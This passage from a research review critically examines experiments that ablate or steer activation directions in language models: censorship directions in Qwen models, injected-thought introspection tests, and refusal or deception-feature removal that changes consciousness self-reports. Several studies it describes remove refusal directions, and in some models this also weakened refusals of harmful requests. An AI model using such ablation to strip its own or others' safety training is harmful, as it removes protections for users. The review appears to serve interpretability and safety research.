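Frank then subtracted the political direction from the activations of four models: GLM-4 9B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 8B. Frank reports that the first three answered correctly after this change, which would mean the direction encoded only a censorship policy.

There is little evidence that the intervention released suppressed facts. Human raters classed 15 of 32 replies (46.9%) as accurate before it and 17 of 32 (53.1%) after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Partly factual replies rose from 5 to 7. Subtracting a safety direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests, gave 14 accurate and 11 partly factual replies, so the political direction was no better at releasing information. There was also little censorship to remove, since only 6 of the 32 original replies were evasive.

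The same problem affects the refusal counts. Frank reports that subtracting the political direction eliminated refusals in every model tested, while subtracting a sentiment, formality or random direction had small, inconsistent effects. But in two of the models, one of these controls changed the number of refusals at least as much as the political direction did. DeepSeek had refused only 2 of 48 prompts, and one control changed its refusal rate by 4.2 percentage points, which is also two prompts. Phi had refused 3, and the control with the largest effect raised that to 7.

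Qwen3 8B refused 17 of 72 prompts, which leaves more room for a real effect, but a direction computed from a broad set of political prompts lowered its refusal rate by only about 4 points. That is roughly three prompts, compared with two for the strongest control. Refusals disappeared completely only on questions about Tiananmen, with a direction that Frank describes as specific to that subject. In the follow-up, which used 120 prompts on 15 subjects, Qwen3 8B refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen and only one other.

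Half of the Tiananmen prompts in the original test had also been used to choose the strength of the intervention. Frank repeated the test with separate prompts and again found almost no refusals. However, the model had refused none of those ten prompts before the intervention, so the repeat could not show that the intervention worked. At two of the six layers, the model refused one prompt after the intervention.

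### Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen

After the intervention, Qwen3 8B did not reveal what happened at Tiananmen Square. It wrote about Pearl Harbor instead, and replaced the Hundred Flowers campaign, a political campaign of the 1950s, with Waterloo. Its replies fell into these categories:

| Reply | Political direction (96 replies) | Safety direction (48 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
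| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank combines the first three rows into a confabulation rate of 72%. Frank's explanation is that Qwen3 8B stores its knowledge of the events along the same direction as its censorship, so removing one removes the other. Subtracting the safety direction produced no wrong events, which seems to confirm that the political direction is special.

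But Frank used multipliers a from 2 to 20, when a = 1 would have removed the direction. Every strength tested therefore reversed the component along the direction, and a = 20 also made it 19 times as large. Frank also reports that most refusals persisted at a = 2. Since none of the 96 replies was a refusal, they probably came mostly from stronger settings.

The choice of control prompts may explain why a reversal would produce these errors. If the direction runs from questions about other countries to questions about China, a large negative component makes the model represent a question about Tiananmen like one about a famous event elsewhere, and Pearl Harbor becomes a reasonable answer. The intervention would then be changing the subject of the question, which violates P2, the premise that the direction carries only the habit. The errors would not show that the model's knowledge of Tiananmen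 is inseparable from its censorship.

The comparison with the safety direction is also less informative than it looks, because the intervention moves an activation by its component along the direction multiplied by a. Suppose a sensitive prompt has a component of 30 along the political direction and 3 along the safety direction. At a = 8, the political intervention moves the activation by 240 and the safety intervention moves it by 24. The safety intervention may do less damage only because it is smaller. A fair random-direction control would move activations by the same distance as the political intervention.

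Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, gives the best evidence against the entanglement explanation. Frank subtracted a fixed multiple of the political direction from the same model's activations. Refusals of the eight Tiananmen prompts fell from 100% to 0%, and the judge models classed the replies under strong subtraction as factual. At a late layer, the component along the direction fell from about 164 without the intervention to about 34 at the highest strength, so the subtraction had weakened it there without reversing it.

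If those replies were factual, Qwen3 8B can state facts it has learned about Tiananmen when the political direction is weakened, and the false answers came from pushing the intervention too far. But human raters checked only whether the replies were refusals, not whether they were true, and the test used only eight prompts on one subject. In another part of Frank's research, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more than Western ones when tested on eight prompts, but the difference fell to 9 points with 32 prompts.

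A direct test would be to set a to 1, or move the component to its average for uncontroversial questions about China, and grade the replies against an answer key. If wrong events still appeared, entanglement would be more plausible. The test could also include asking the modified model where Tiananmen Square is. If it couldn't answer, the edit would have disrupted its ability to identify the subject, whether or not it had also removed the censorship.

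### Slanted answers in place of refusals

A model can also censor a subject without refusing to discuss it. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how strongly each answer followed the Communist Party's position, from 1 for neutral to 5 for propaganda:

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
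| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The models' answers to comparable questions about Western countries averaged about 1. A benchmark that counts refusals would therefore rate the newest models as the least censored.

The follow-up found a similar pattern with 24 prompts. Refusals rose from 4% in Qwen2.5 to 33% in Qwen3, then fell to 0% in both Qwen3.5 models, while the slant score rose from 2.62 to 5.0. The exact scores are uncertain, because Gemini tends to label replies as politically evasive when people do not. In another set of 96 replies, it labelled 43 as evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. On the questions that Casademunt and colleagues used, the much larger Qwen3.5 397B still refused 19% of the time, and 44% of its replies contained a falsehood.

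P1, the premise that post-training is responsible, is harder to establish for slanted answers than for refusals. A base model is unlikely to have learned from ordinary text to refuse questions about Tiananmen, but it may well have learned the official account, especially from Chinese text, where that account is common. Asking the base model the same questions in both languages would help to show whether the slant came from pretraining or post-training, but these experiments used only post-trained models.

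They also change what an experiment should measure. If a model never refuses, there are no refusals to compute a direction from or for an ablation to remove. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) therefore used a judging model that counts official narratives, changes of subject and omissions as refusals. By this measure, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 92% of 340 sensitive prompts.

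Their way of computing the direction also addresses the problem with Frank's controls. One of their datasets compares sensitive prompts about China with general questions about China, so the difference between them cannot simply be the country. A larger dataset adds mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation. They also adjusted the difference in means for how much activations normally vary:

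v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (average on refused prompts − average on answered prompts)

Here Σ describes how activations vary across the answered prompts, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the averages differ by 2 in each of two dimensions, but the answered prompts have a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. If we ignore λ, dividing by the variances gives adjusted differences of 0.5 and 2. The second dimension gets more weight because a difference of 2 is more unusual there.

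Subtracting a small multiple of this direction at 16 layers cut the 80B model's refusal rate on politically sensitive prompts to 24%, while the model still refused 99% of harmful requests. The intervention was less selective in two 4B models. Their political refusals fell to 33–35%, but their refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98–99% to 78% in one model and 55% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent the two kinds of refusal more similarly.

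Even in the 80B model, the intervention affected more than Chinese censorship. Accuracy on engineering questions dropped from 77% to 68%. Adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised the refusal rate on questions about politics outside China from 25% to as much as 72%. One such question was whether the EU would be better off with a different Commission president.

The researchers say that the model encodes substantial knowledge of the censored subjects and give examples of balanced answers, but they did not measure whether the new answers were correct. They used a model to check the answers for refusals, evasions and official narratives, so a confident answer about Pearl Harbor could be classed as compliance.

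## Reports of injected thoughts: self-knowledge that can be checked

Claims about censored facts can be checked against public sources, but a model's claims about its own internal state usually can't be checked, because nobody can look up what the state was. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by creating the state. An experimenter adds a known concept to the model's activations and asks whether the model notices an unusual thought. Because the experimenter knows which concept was added, each report can be judged right or wrong, which satisfies P4 (the premise that the new answer is correct). Other researchers have since removed the refusal direction during this test to see whether post-training teaches models to deny something they could report.

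### Concept injection

Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracting the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". Injecting the concept means adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations, which is ordinary activation steering. The injection strength is the size of that multiple.

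The experimenters first tell the model that an interpretability researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so in half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The model has to report the thought before it mentions the concept, since otherwise it could infer the injection from its own strange output.

Three rates summarise the results:

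- The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports an injected thought.
- The false positive rate is the share of trials without an injection in which it reports one anyway.
- The identification rate is the share of injection trials in which it names the right concept.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a model that always says "yes" detects every injection.

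Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named about 20% of injected concepts at the best layer and strength, with no false positives in 100 trials. Only the detection and the name can be checked. Lindsey warns that other details in a model's report, such as a claim that the thought felt too intense, may be made up.

Lindsey also tested versions of Claude that Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals. Some older models did better with this training, but others reported many thoughts that nobody had injected. This was an early sign that refusal training affects reports of injected thoughts.

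### Removing refusal from Gemma 3 27B

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suspected that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts. They removed directions computed from harmful and harmless requests from Gemma 3 27B and repeated Lindsey's test:

| | Original model | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detection with correct naming | 4.6% | 24.1% |
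| False positives | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Share of detections named correctly | 43% | 38% |

The last row divides the second row by the first. Removing refusal produced five times as many correctly named thoughts, but the model was no better at naming the thoughts it detected. Of the 53 extra detections per 100 injections, about 20 included the correct name.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of ablation. Macar and colleagues used an injection strength of 2 because the ablated model became incoherent at higher strengths. At strength 4, the original model detected 38% of injections on average, still without false positives. Doubling the strength therefore produces about half of the improvement without removing refusal. The absence of false positives also depends on the prompt. It holds for trials numbered 1 to 10, but announcing "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about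 apples.

The result is a little surprising, because Khindkar and Povarova had found that disabling harm-related features in Gemma 2 9B left the model's refusals of questions about itself intact. Joad and colleagues describe a direction shared by many kinds of refusal, which could explain the difference.

Macar and colleagues used a nonstandard ablation. They divided the layers into 14 groups and ran an automatic search to choose how much of the direction to remove in each. The search optimized for coherent compliance with harmful requests, not for detecting injections. They then repeated the test on five models, including Gemma, with one weight per model, which removed between 1% and 30% of the component at each layer. At the best layer and strength, the detection rate minus the false positive rate rose by between 14.6 points (Olmo 3.1 32B) and 58.2 points (Gemma). But each setting had only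 ten control trials, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the effect. At strength 2, the average gain ranged from almost nothing for Olmo to 32.9 points for Gemma.

Removing random directions of matched size mostly gave no improvement, a much cleaner control than in the survey experiments of Zahraei and colleagues. The evidence for P2 (the premise that the direction carries only the habit) is also fairly good. The experimenters removed the same directions whether or not they had injected anything, so the removal gave the model no information about which kind of trial it was in. The main direction along which the concept vectors vary also separates the concepts Gemma detects from those it misses, and it is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09).

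### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues also traced how an injection leads to a report. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, to break MLP computation into features, and found two groups of them.

The first group of features, called gates, promotes the answer "No". Gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. The most important gate, in layer 45 of 62, normally responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no". The second group, called evidence carriers, sits mainly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, some specific to one concept and others responding to things like interjections. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. When the gates are suppressed enough, the model can answer "Yes".

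To test this, the researchers reset features to the values they have without an injection. Resetting 200 gates cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. With the gates reset, a model forced to begin its reply by claiming a thought named the right concept in 46.2% of cases, down from 57.7%, so naming depends much less on the gates than detection does. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

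The gates work the same way in the ablated model, so removing refusal does not remove the default "No". It is unclear how removing refusal raises detection, but Macar and colleagues suggest it may open other routes for the evidence.

A trained vector did better than ablation. Macar and colleagues added a single bias vector to one layer's output at all times and trained it on examples with 400 concepts and the correct reports. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, with no false positives. A constant vector cannot contain the answers for concepts that were not in its training examples, so the information must have come from the model's activations. Training may still have taught the model how to use that information. They think the vector mostly amplified existing mechanisms, because the layers where injection worked best stayed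 much the same.

The vector did not improve self-knowledge in general. With it, Gemma recognised 16.1% of replies that someone else had written in its name, compared with 36.3% without it. When a hint had changed its answer to an MMLU question, it mentioned the hint in 21.5% of cases, down from 37.5%. Its replies in these tests were also about half as long, so the vector seems to have made the model more assertive as well as better at reporting injections.

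### A signal that fades before the output

In these experiments the injection is still active while the model answers, so it might act on the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while the model processed a fixed opening exchange, then asking about it in the next turn. The text before the answer was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from stored activations.

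By default, the probability of "yes" was almost the same with an injection (0.3%) as without one (0.2%). The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The document was the same in both cases, so it could not reveal whether an injection had taken place. As with the best prompts for censored facts, this is good evidence for P3 (the premise that the model already held the information), and it needed no ablation.

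The logit lens, which reads a provisional answer from an earlier layer, showed a difference between injected and ordinary conversations starting around layer 48 of 64. The difference peaked at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar late drop in two much larger models.

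The drop looks like suppression, but post-training may not have caused it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that pretraining text rarely describes an AI that can introspect, which would also make "yes" an unlikely answer. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no". They did not test a base model, so P1 (the premise that post-training is responsible) remains open here.

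The effect of the document is also hard to interpret. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the average of the accuracies on injected and ordinary conversations was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless Latin filler. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document reduced this average from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the false positive rate rose to 97%. A prompt can evidently make a model report injected thoughts that aren't there, as well as help it report real ones.

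### The pull towards "yes"

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", it seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But they also injected the same concepts while asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.19 for the question about thoughts and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in this model.

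Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude and found that injection did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions. This is weaker evidence against a general bias toward "yes" than it seems, because the effect of the same increase in log-odds depends on the starting probability of "yes". Adding 4 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to notice in a count of answers, but it raises a probability of 12% to 88%. A model is usually far more certain that people can't breathe underwater than that it has no injected thought.

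Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore included questions that their model was unsure about. The probability of "yes" shifted by less than 0.2 points on obvious factual questions, but by up to 25.8 points on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, it shifted more on these misconceptions than on the question about injection. With the informative document, the shift was larger on the question about injection, at 39.1 points. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on the answer to that question, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the shift.

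The objection also applies to the refusal ablation. The ablated Gemma had a false positive rate of 7.3% and a detection rate of 63.8%. In log-odds, these are −2.5 and 0.6, so injection added about 3.1. The original model's detection rate was 10.8%, or −2.1 in log-odds, so ablation added about 2.7. If the two effects add, the original model should have had a false positive rate of about 0.5%, close to the 0% that Macar and colleagues observed. Ablation may therefore have made Gemma more likely to say "yes" whether or not a thought was injected, without making it any better at telling the two cases apart.

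Removing a habit of denial should have roughly this effect, leaving the information the same but making the model more willing to report it. But the numbers would look the same if the 3.1 were a general push towards "yes" on every question. Asking the ablated model unrelated questions of similar difficulty, with and without an injection, would distinguish the two explanations.

Macar and colleagues have other evidence against a general push toward "yes". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, Gemma should detect at most one of the two opposite injections. It detected both for 23.3% of the pairs. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection.

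Questions without a yes-or-no answer avoid the problem. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one had changed. Llama 3.1 8B picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, where chance is 10%, and could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models located injections above chance even with the position labels shuffled, but did poorly when the concept word appeared in the text and nothing was injected. So a small model can use information about where its activations have changed, even though its "yes" answers carry no such information. Llama could do this only when the injection came in the early layers, whereas detection in Claude and Gemma worked best in the middle or later layers, so the mechanisms may well be different.

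### Noticing a thought and naming it

Naming the right concept may be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than saying "yes" when asked whether a thought was injected. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any reply, so the model can give the right name without representing that it has a thought about bread. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing, meaning that the intervention causes an accurate report by a path that doesn't run through the state the report describes. Detecting that a thought was injected is less vulnerable to this problem, because nothing about bread suggests that a researcher has been injecting thoughts. The correct names in Gemma's reports therefore add little to the case for self-knowledge.

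Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reduced the risk by asking for a number instead of a word. After removing the injection, they gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one had been injected. A general boost to the word "love" would not favour the right digit. Near the last layers, the model's choices carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept by default and 1.05 bits with the informative document, out of a possible 3.17. The model picked "programming" for 99.7% of programming injections, but also for many injections of other concepts, and it almost never identified cats or bread. The researchers concede that the concept may just have remained active, with no separate process monitoring it.

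Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. In the large open models they tested, wrong guesses about the injected concept tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and they came earlier in the reply than correct ones. This fits Gemma's results after ablation, when it failed to name the concept correctly in more than 60% of its detections.

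Even the claim that a model can tell "something is wrong" may overstate its self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed Lindsey's original test, often reported these trials as injections. Both models still failed to distinguish the prompts from injections when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer. They may be responding to anything unusual, whether in the prompt or in their activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a strange prompt also changes activations, so a model could have access to the change and be confused only about its source.

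### The same training that created the ability

If refusal training had hidden an ability learned in pretraining, the base model should show it. But Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B could not distinguish injection trials from control trials. It reported a thought in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials.

They then looked for the stage at which the ability appears, using the public checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B and some short training runs of their own. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a negative number means that the model reported thoughts more often when there were none:

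| Training | Difference |
|---|---|
| Official model after SFT | −11.5 |
| Official model after DPO | +9.8 |
| SFT model, then a short DPO run | +14.4 |
| Same run, with preferred and rejected answers swapped at random | +0.6 |
| Same run, with every pair swapped | −21.8 |
| SFT model, then more SFT on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

The ability seems to come from training on comparisons between better and worse answers. It does not depend on safety examples, since a DPO run without them still reached +11.5.

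This complicates P1. Post-training did install refusal, as P1 requires. But the usual check for concealment is whether the base model gives the answer that the assistant withholds, and here the base model fails to report injections. One part of post-training apparently created the ability to report them, and another part suppressed it. Removing the refusal direction then reveals an ability that the assistant has but the base model lacked.

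However, the base model may already have the information. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked the base version of Olmo 3 32B which of nine sentences had changed. With a strong injection at the first layer, it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for chance. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when the injection was at layer 6. So preference training may have taught models to answer a yes-or-no question about their activations using information that a base model can already report in another form.

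That information is also easy to extract. A linear probe located the injection with 98.3% accuracy after only 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance. Even before pretraining, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. A large injection leaves a trace in later activations whatever the network has learned, so a model doesn't need a general ability to inspect its own processing to locate it.

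The claim that post-training both created and suppressed the ability also combines results from different models. In Olmo, whose training stages are public, removing the refusal direction had almost no average effect at strength 2. In Gemma, where removing it had a large effect, the researchers' own DPO runs on the base model reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat model. Researchers could find the stage at which the model gains a signal that refusal can hide by removing the refusal direction from each Olmo checkpoint and asking both whether and where an injection took place.

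## Denials of feelings and consciousness: self-reports that cannot be checked

Experimenters can check a model's report of a concept they injected, but not its statement that it is or isn't conscious. Researchers don't agree on which physical or computational processes produce experience, so they have no independent standard for judging either answer and can't establish P4 (the premise that the new answer is correct). They can still test, at least in part, whether post-training caused the denial and whether the model internally represents it as false.

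The denials are worth testing in this way because they are so uniform and because developers have an obvious reason to train them. A chatbot that claims to have feelings may reinforce a user's delusions or win misplaced trust. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measures trained denial in 115 models and argues that if training teaches a model to deny preferences that its behavior plainly shows, people have less reason to believe its reports about its intentions or safety.

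### Where the denials come from

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced denials of feelings and consciousness through the training of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The study covered 66 pretraining checkpoints, three post-training stages of OLMo 2 and about 90,000 generated continuations, and counted relevant phrases in four bodies of training text. The stock denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on these dialogues made first-person AI language the default, and preference training then suppressed the remaining claims to have feelings or consciousness.

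This is strong evidence for P1 (the premise that post-training is responsible), though the models had only 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. The habit also depends heavily on the chat format. Removing the special tokens that mark whose turn it is made the post-trained models behave largely like base models again, a larger effect than any rewording of the questions had.

A base model's answer does little to show what the denial conceals. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which 52-billion-parameter models, both base and fine-tuned, agreed with statements such as "I have phenomenal consciousness" 90–95% of the time. But the "I" in a base model's continuations can refer to anyone. Even the post-trained OLMo described an ordinary human day when Šekrst asked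 it for its own diary.

### Suppressing deception features in Llama 3.3 70B

Berg and colleagues obtained the best-known result by intervening on a model. To get the model to attend to its own processing, they first told it to create a "self-referential feedback loop", focus on focus itself, avoid "abstract, third-person explanations" and keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model replied, they asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was.

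They tried this on seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models, with 50 runs per condition. The models reported an experience in 66–100% of runs. The three control conditions were a prompt about Roman history, a prompt about consciousness as a concept, and no opening prompt. Six of the models reported an experience in at most 2% of the control runs. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported one in every run without an opening prompt.

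These rates depend on a judging model that accepted even a minimal description of an experiential state as a report of experience. Berg and colleagues quote "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience" as an example of Claude 4 Opus's replies without an opening prompt. The judge classed all 50 replies in that condition as reports of experience, so it apparently counted some expressions of uncertainty. The opening prompt may also discourage denial directly, because it tells the model to avoid abstract explanations, and "As an AI language model, I do not have..." is that kind of explanation. The control prompts contain no such instruction.

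The researchers then looked for the mechanism in Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations they could change. They chose sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential prompt, they asked whether the model was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer as honestly as possible. In each run they picked two to four of the features at random and either suppressed or amplified them. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 runs with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 runs with them amplified.

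Berg and colleagues tested whether the features were related to honesty by making the same changes while the model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it scored higher with them suppressed in 28 of 29 categories.

They also ran two sets of controls, with 20 runs per condition. The model never reported an experience after any of the three control prompts, whichever way they steered the features. On requests for violent, sexual and other content that post-training discourages, suppressing the features left the ratings at or near the bottom of a five-point scale. So suppressing them does not seem to undo post-training in general.

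### Honesty, persona or a push towards yes

Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims of consciousness were role-play, amplifying role-play features should produce more of them. It produced fewer, so perhaps the model is role-playing when it denies experience. They don't conclude that the model is conscious, and they allow that it may imitate human self-description without internally representing this as a performance. Suppressing role-play features would not stop such imitation.

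The argument relies on the feature labels, and a label can fail to describe what a feature does when used for steering. Ronge and colleagues (2026) reproduced basic feature steering on Llama 3.1 but urge caution about such methods. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random features can do about as well as trained ones on standard tests, including tests of causal editing. Berg and colleagues report no control with random features, even though earlier experiments on refusal and expressed doubt showed how much effect random directions can sometimes have.

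The replies produced when the features were amplified also suggest a problem with P2 (the premise that the direction carries only the habit). The model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" in one reply and called its words a fabrication in another. The features may have introduced the idea of a machine faking a mind, and a model writing about such a machine will deny being conscious. Suppressing the features would move the model away from that idea, regardless of what it represents about itself.

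The 96% and 16% figures come from opposite pushes, as do the extremes compared in Gemma's expressed confidence. Suppression meant adding a negative multiple of each feature. These features are normally zero or positive, so a large enough negative push goes beyond removing them. The TruthfulQA result also compares opposite pushes. A model pushed towards deception should give more false answers, so the gap doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than it was without steering.

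A general push towards "yes" could also explain the result. *Introspection or entropy?*, a replication of concept injection in 14 open models, found that how far steering shifts a yes-or-no answer depends on how confident the model already was. The lack of claims after control prompts is therefore weaker evidence against a general push. The rise from 16% to 96% is 4.8 in log-odds, so steering in each direction might account for about 2.4. If the chance of a claim after a control prompt is 0.1%, adding 2.4 raises it to only about 1.1%, and 20 runs would most likely still contain no claims. Berg and colleagues could test for a general push by using the same opening prompt, suppressing the same features, and asking unrelated yes-or-no questions on which the model is undecided.

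They also argue against invention on the grounds that the seven models, when asked for five adjectives describing their current state, gave more similar answers after the self-referential prompt than after the controls. The average cosine similarity was 0.657, compared with 0.628 after the history prompt. The difference is small, and typical adjectives such as "focused", "present" and "recursive" echo the prompt.

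### Removing refusal from three small models

Berg and colleagues chose features that seemed related to deception. Kim, Street and colleagues instead removed the ordinary refusal direction and measured what else changed. Their first paper, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), used ablation alone. A longer paper, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026), added steering with a "consciousness vector".

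They computed the refusal direction from 260 harmful and 260 harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and removed it at every layer of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first paper, they checked whether the harmful requests concerned machine minds. A judging model classified 97.7% of them as containing no mind attribution, so the direction was not simply built from denials of consciousness.

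The models rated from 0 to 10 how far they were conscious, sentient, an agent and a person, and whether they had a soul. They also rated the minds of other things, with questions such as whether a car has free will or the ocean has consciousness. The researchers repeated each question 100 times per model, and they had put most of the questions about other things to 500 people in the United States in 2023. The averages over the three models were:

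| Rated mind of | Original models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Oceans, trees and other non-animal nature | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

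Ratings of belief in God also rose, from 4.58 on a six-point scale to 4.81 with ablation and 5.01 with the vector. Ablation did not significantly change accuracy on MMLU or on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states, so a general loss of ability does not explain the higher ratings after ablation. The vector, however, lowered accuracy on one of the mental-state tests by 6.8 percentage points.

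Self-ratings rose under the consciousness vector partly because of how Kim and colleagues made and applied it. They computed the vector from replies that affirmed or denied consciousness, then considered only layers and strengths that raised the self-ratings by 2 to 7 points. The ratings of other things are more informative because the researchers didn't select for changes in them.

The ablation result also varies greatly between models. These are the ratings for the question about being conscious:

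| Model | Original | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.34 | 6.29 | 7.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.88 | 7.56 | 7.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.15 | 5.98 |

About three quarters of the average increase in self-ratings after ablation came from Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model. Gemma 2 9B went on denying consciousness almost completely, although the same ablation made it comply with most harmful requests. This fits Khindkar and Povarova's finding that the same model refuses harmful requests and questions about itself through largely separate features. (In the first paper the increases were less uneven, at 3.2 points for Gemma 2 2B, 1.8 for Gemma 2 9B and 1.3 for Llama.)

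### Restored beliefs or higher ratings

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppressed the models' attributions of mind and their spiritual beliefs, and that the interventions restored them. Most of the ratings do not support this conclusion when compared with people's ratings. The original models were within 0.2 points of the human average for chatbots, technology and non-animal nature, and were clearly too low only for animals. Averaged over these four categories, the original models differed from the human ratings by 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 after ablation and 3.8 with the vector.

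Another explanation is that the interventions pulled every rating towards the same high value. Steered models gave televisions, mountains, cows and people almost the same rating, about 7. A simple formula describes this:

new rating = old rating + k(7 − old rating)

With the vector, k is between 0.96 and 1.18 for everything except humans. With ablation, k is between 0.35 and 0.54. The number 7 is chosen to fit, but the formula would explain why ratings of humans seemed unaffected, since they started at 7. Kim and colleagues suggest that technology and chatbots ended up furthest above the ratings people give because the models have an AI-centred bias. A pull towards 7 would have the same effect on anything that people rate low.

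The 13 questions about the supernatural follow the same pattern, on a scale from 0 (definitely does not exist) to 3 (definitely does):

| | Original models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vampires | 0.84 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| Ghosts | 1.23 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| Karma | 1.32 | 1.84 | 2.15 |
| Loch Ness monster | 1.25 | 1.35 | 2.05 |
| Hypnotism | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

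With the vector, all 13 averages were between 2.05 and 2.16, close to "probably does exist", so the ratings no longer separated hypnotism, which people practise, from vampires. Ablation was more selective. Karma and the Loch Ness monster started with similar ratings, but karma's rose by 0.52 and the monster's by only 0.10, which a uniform upward shift can't explain.

Some of these questions have known answers. Vampires do not exist and television sets have no emotions, yet both interventions shifted the models' answers towards the opposite. When an intervention makes answers we can check less accurate, it gives us no reason to trust the uncheckable answers it also changes.

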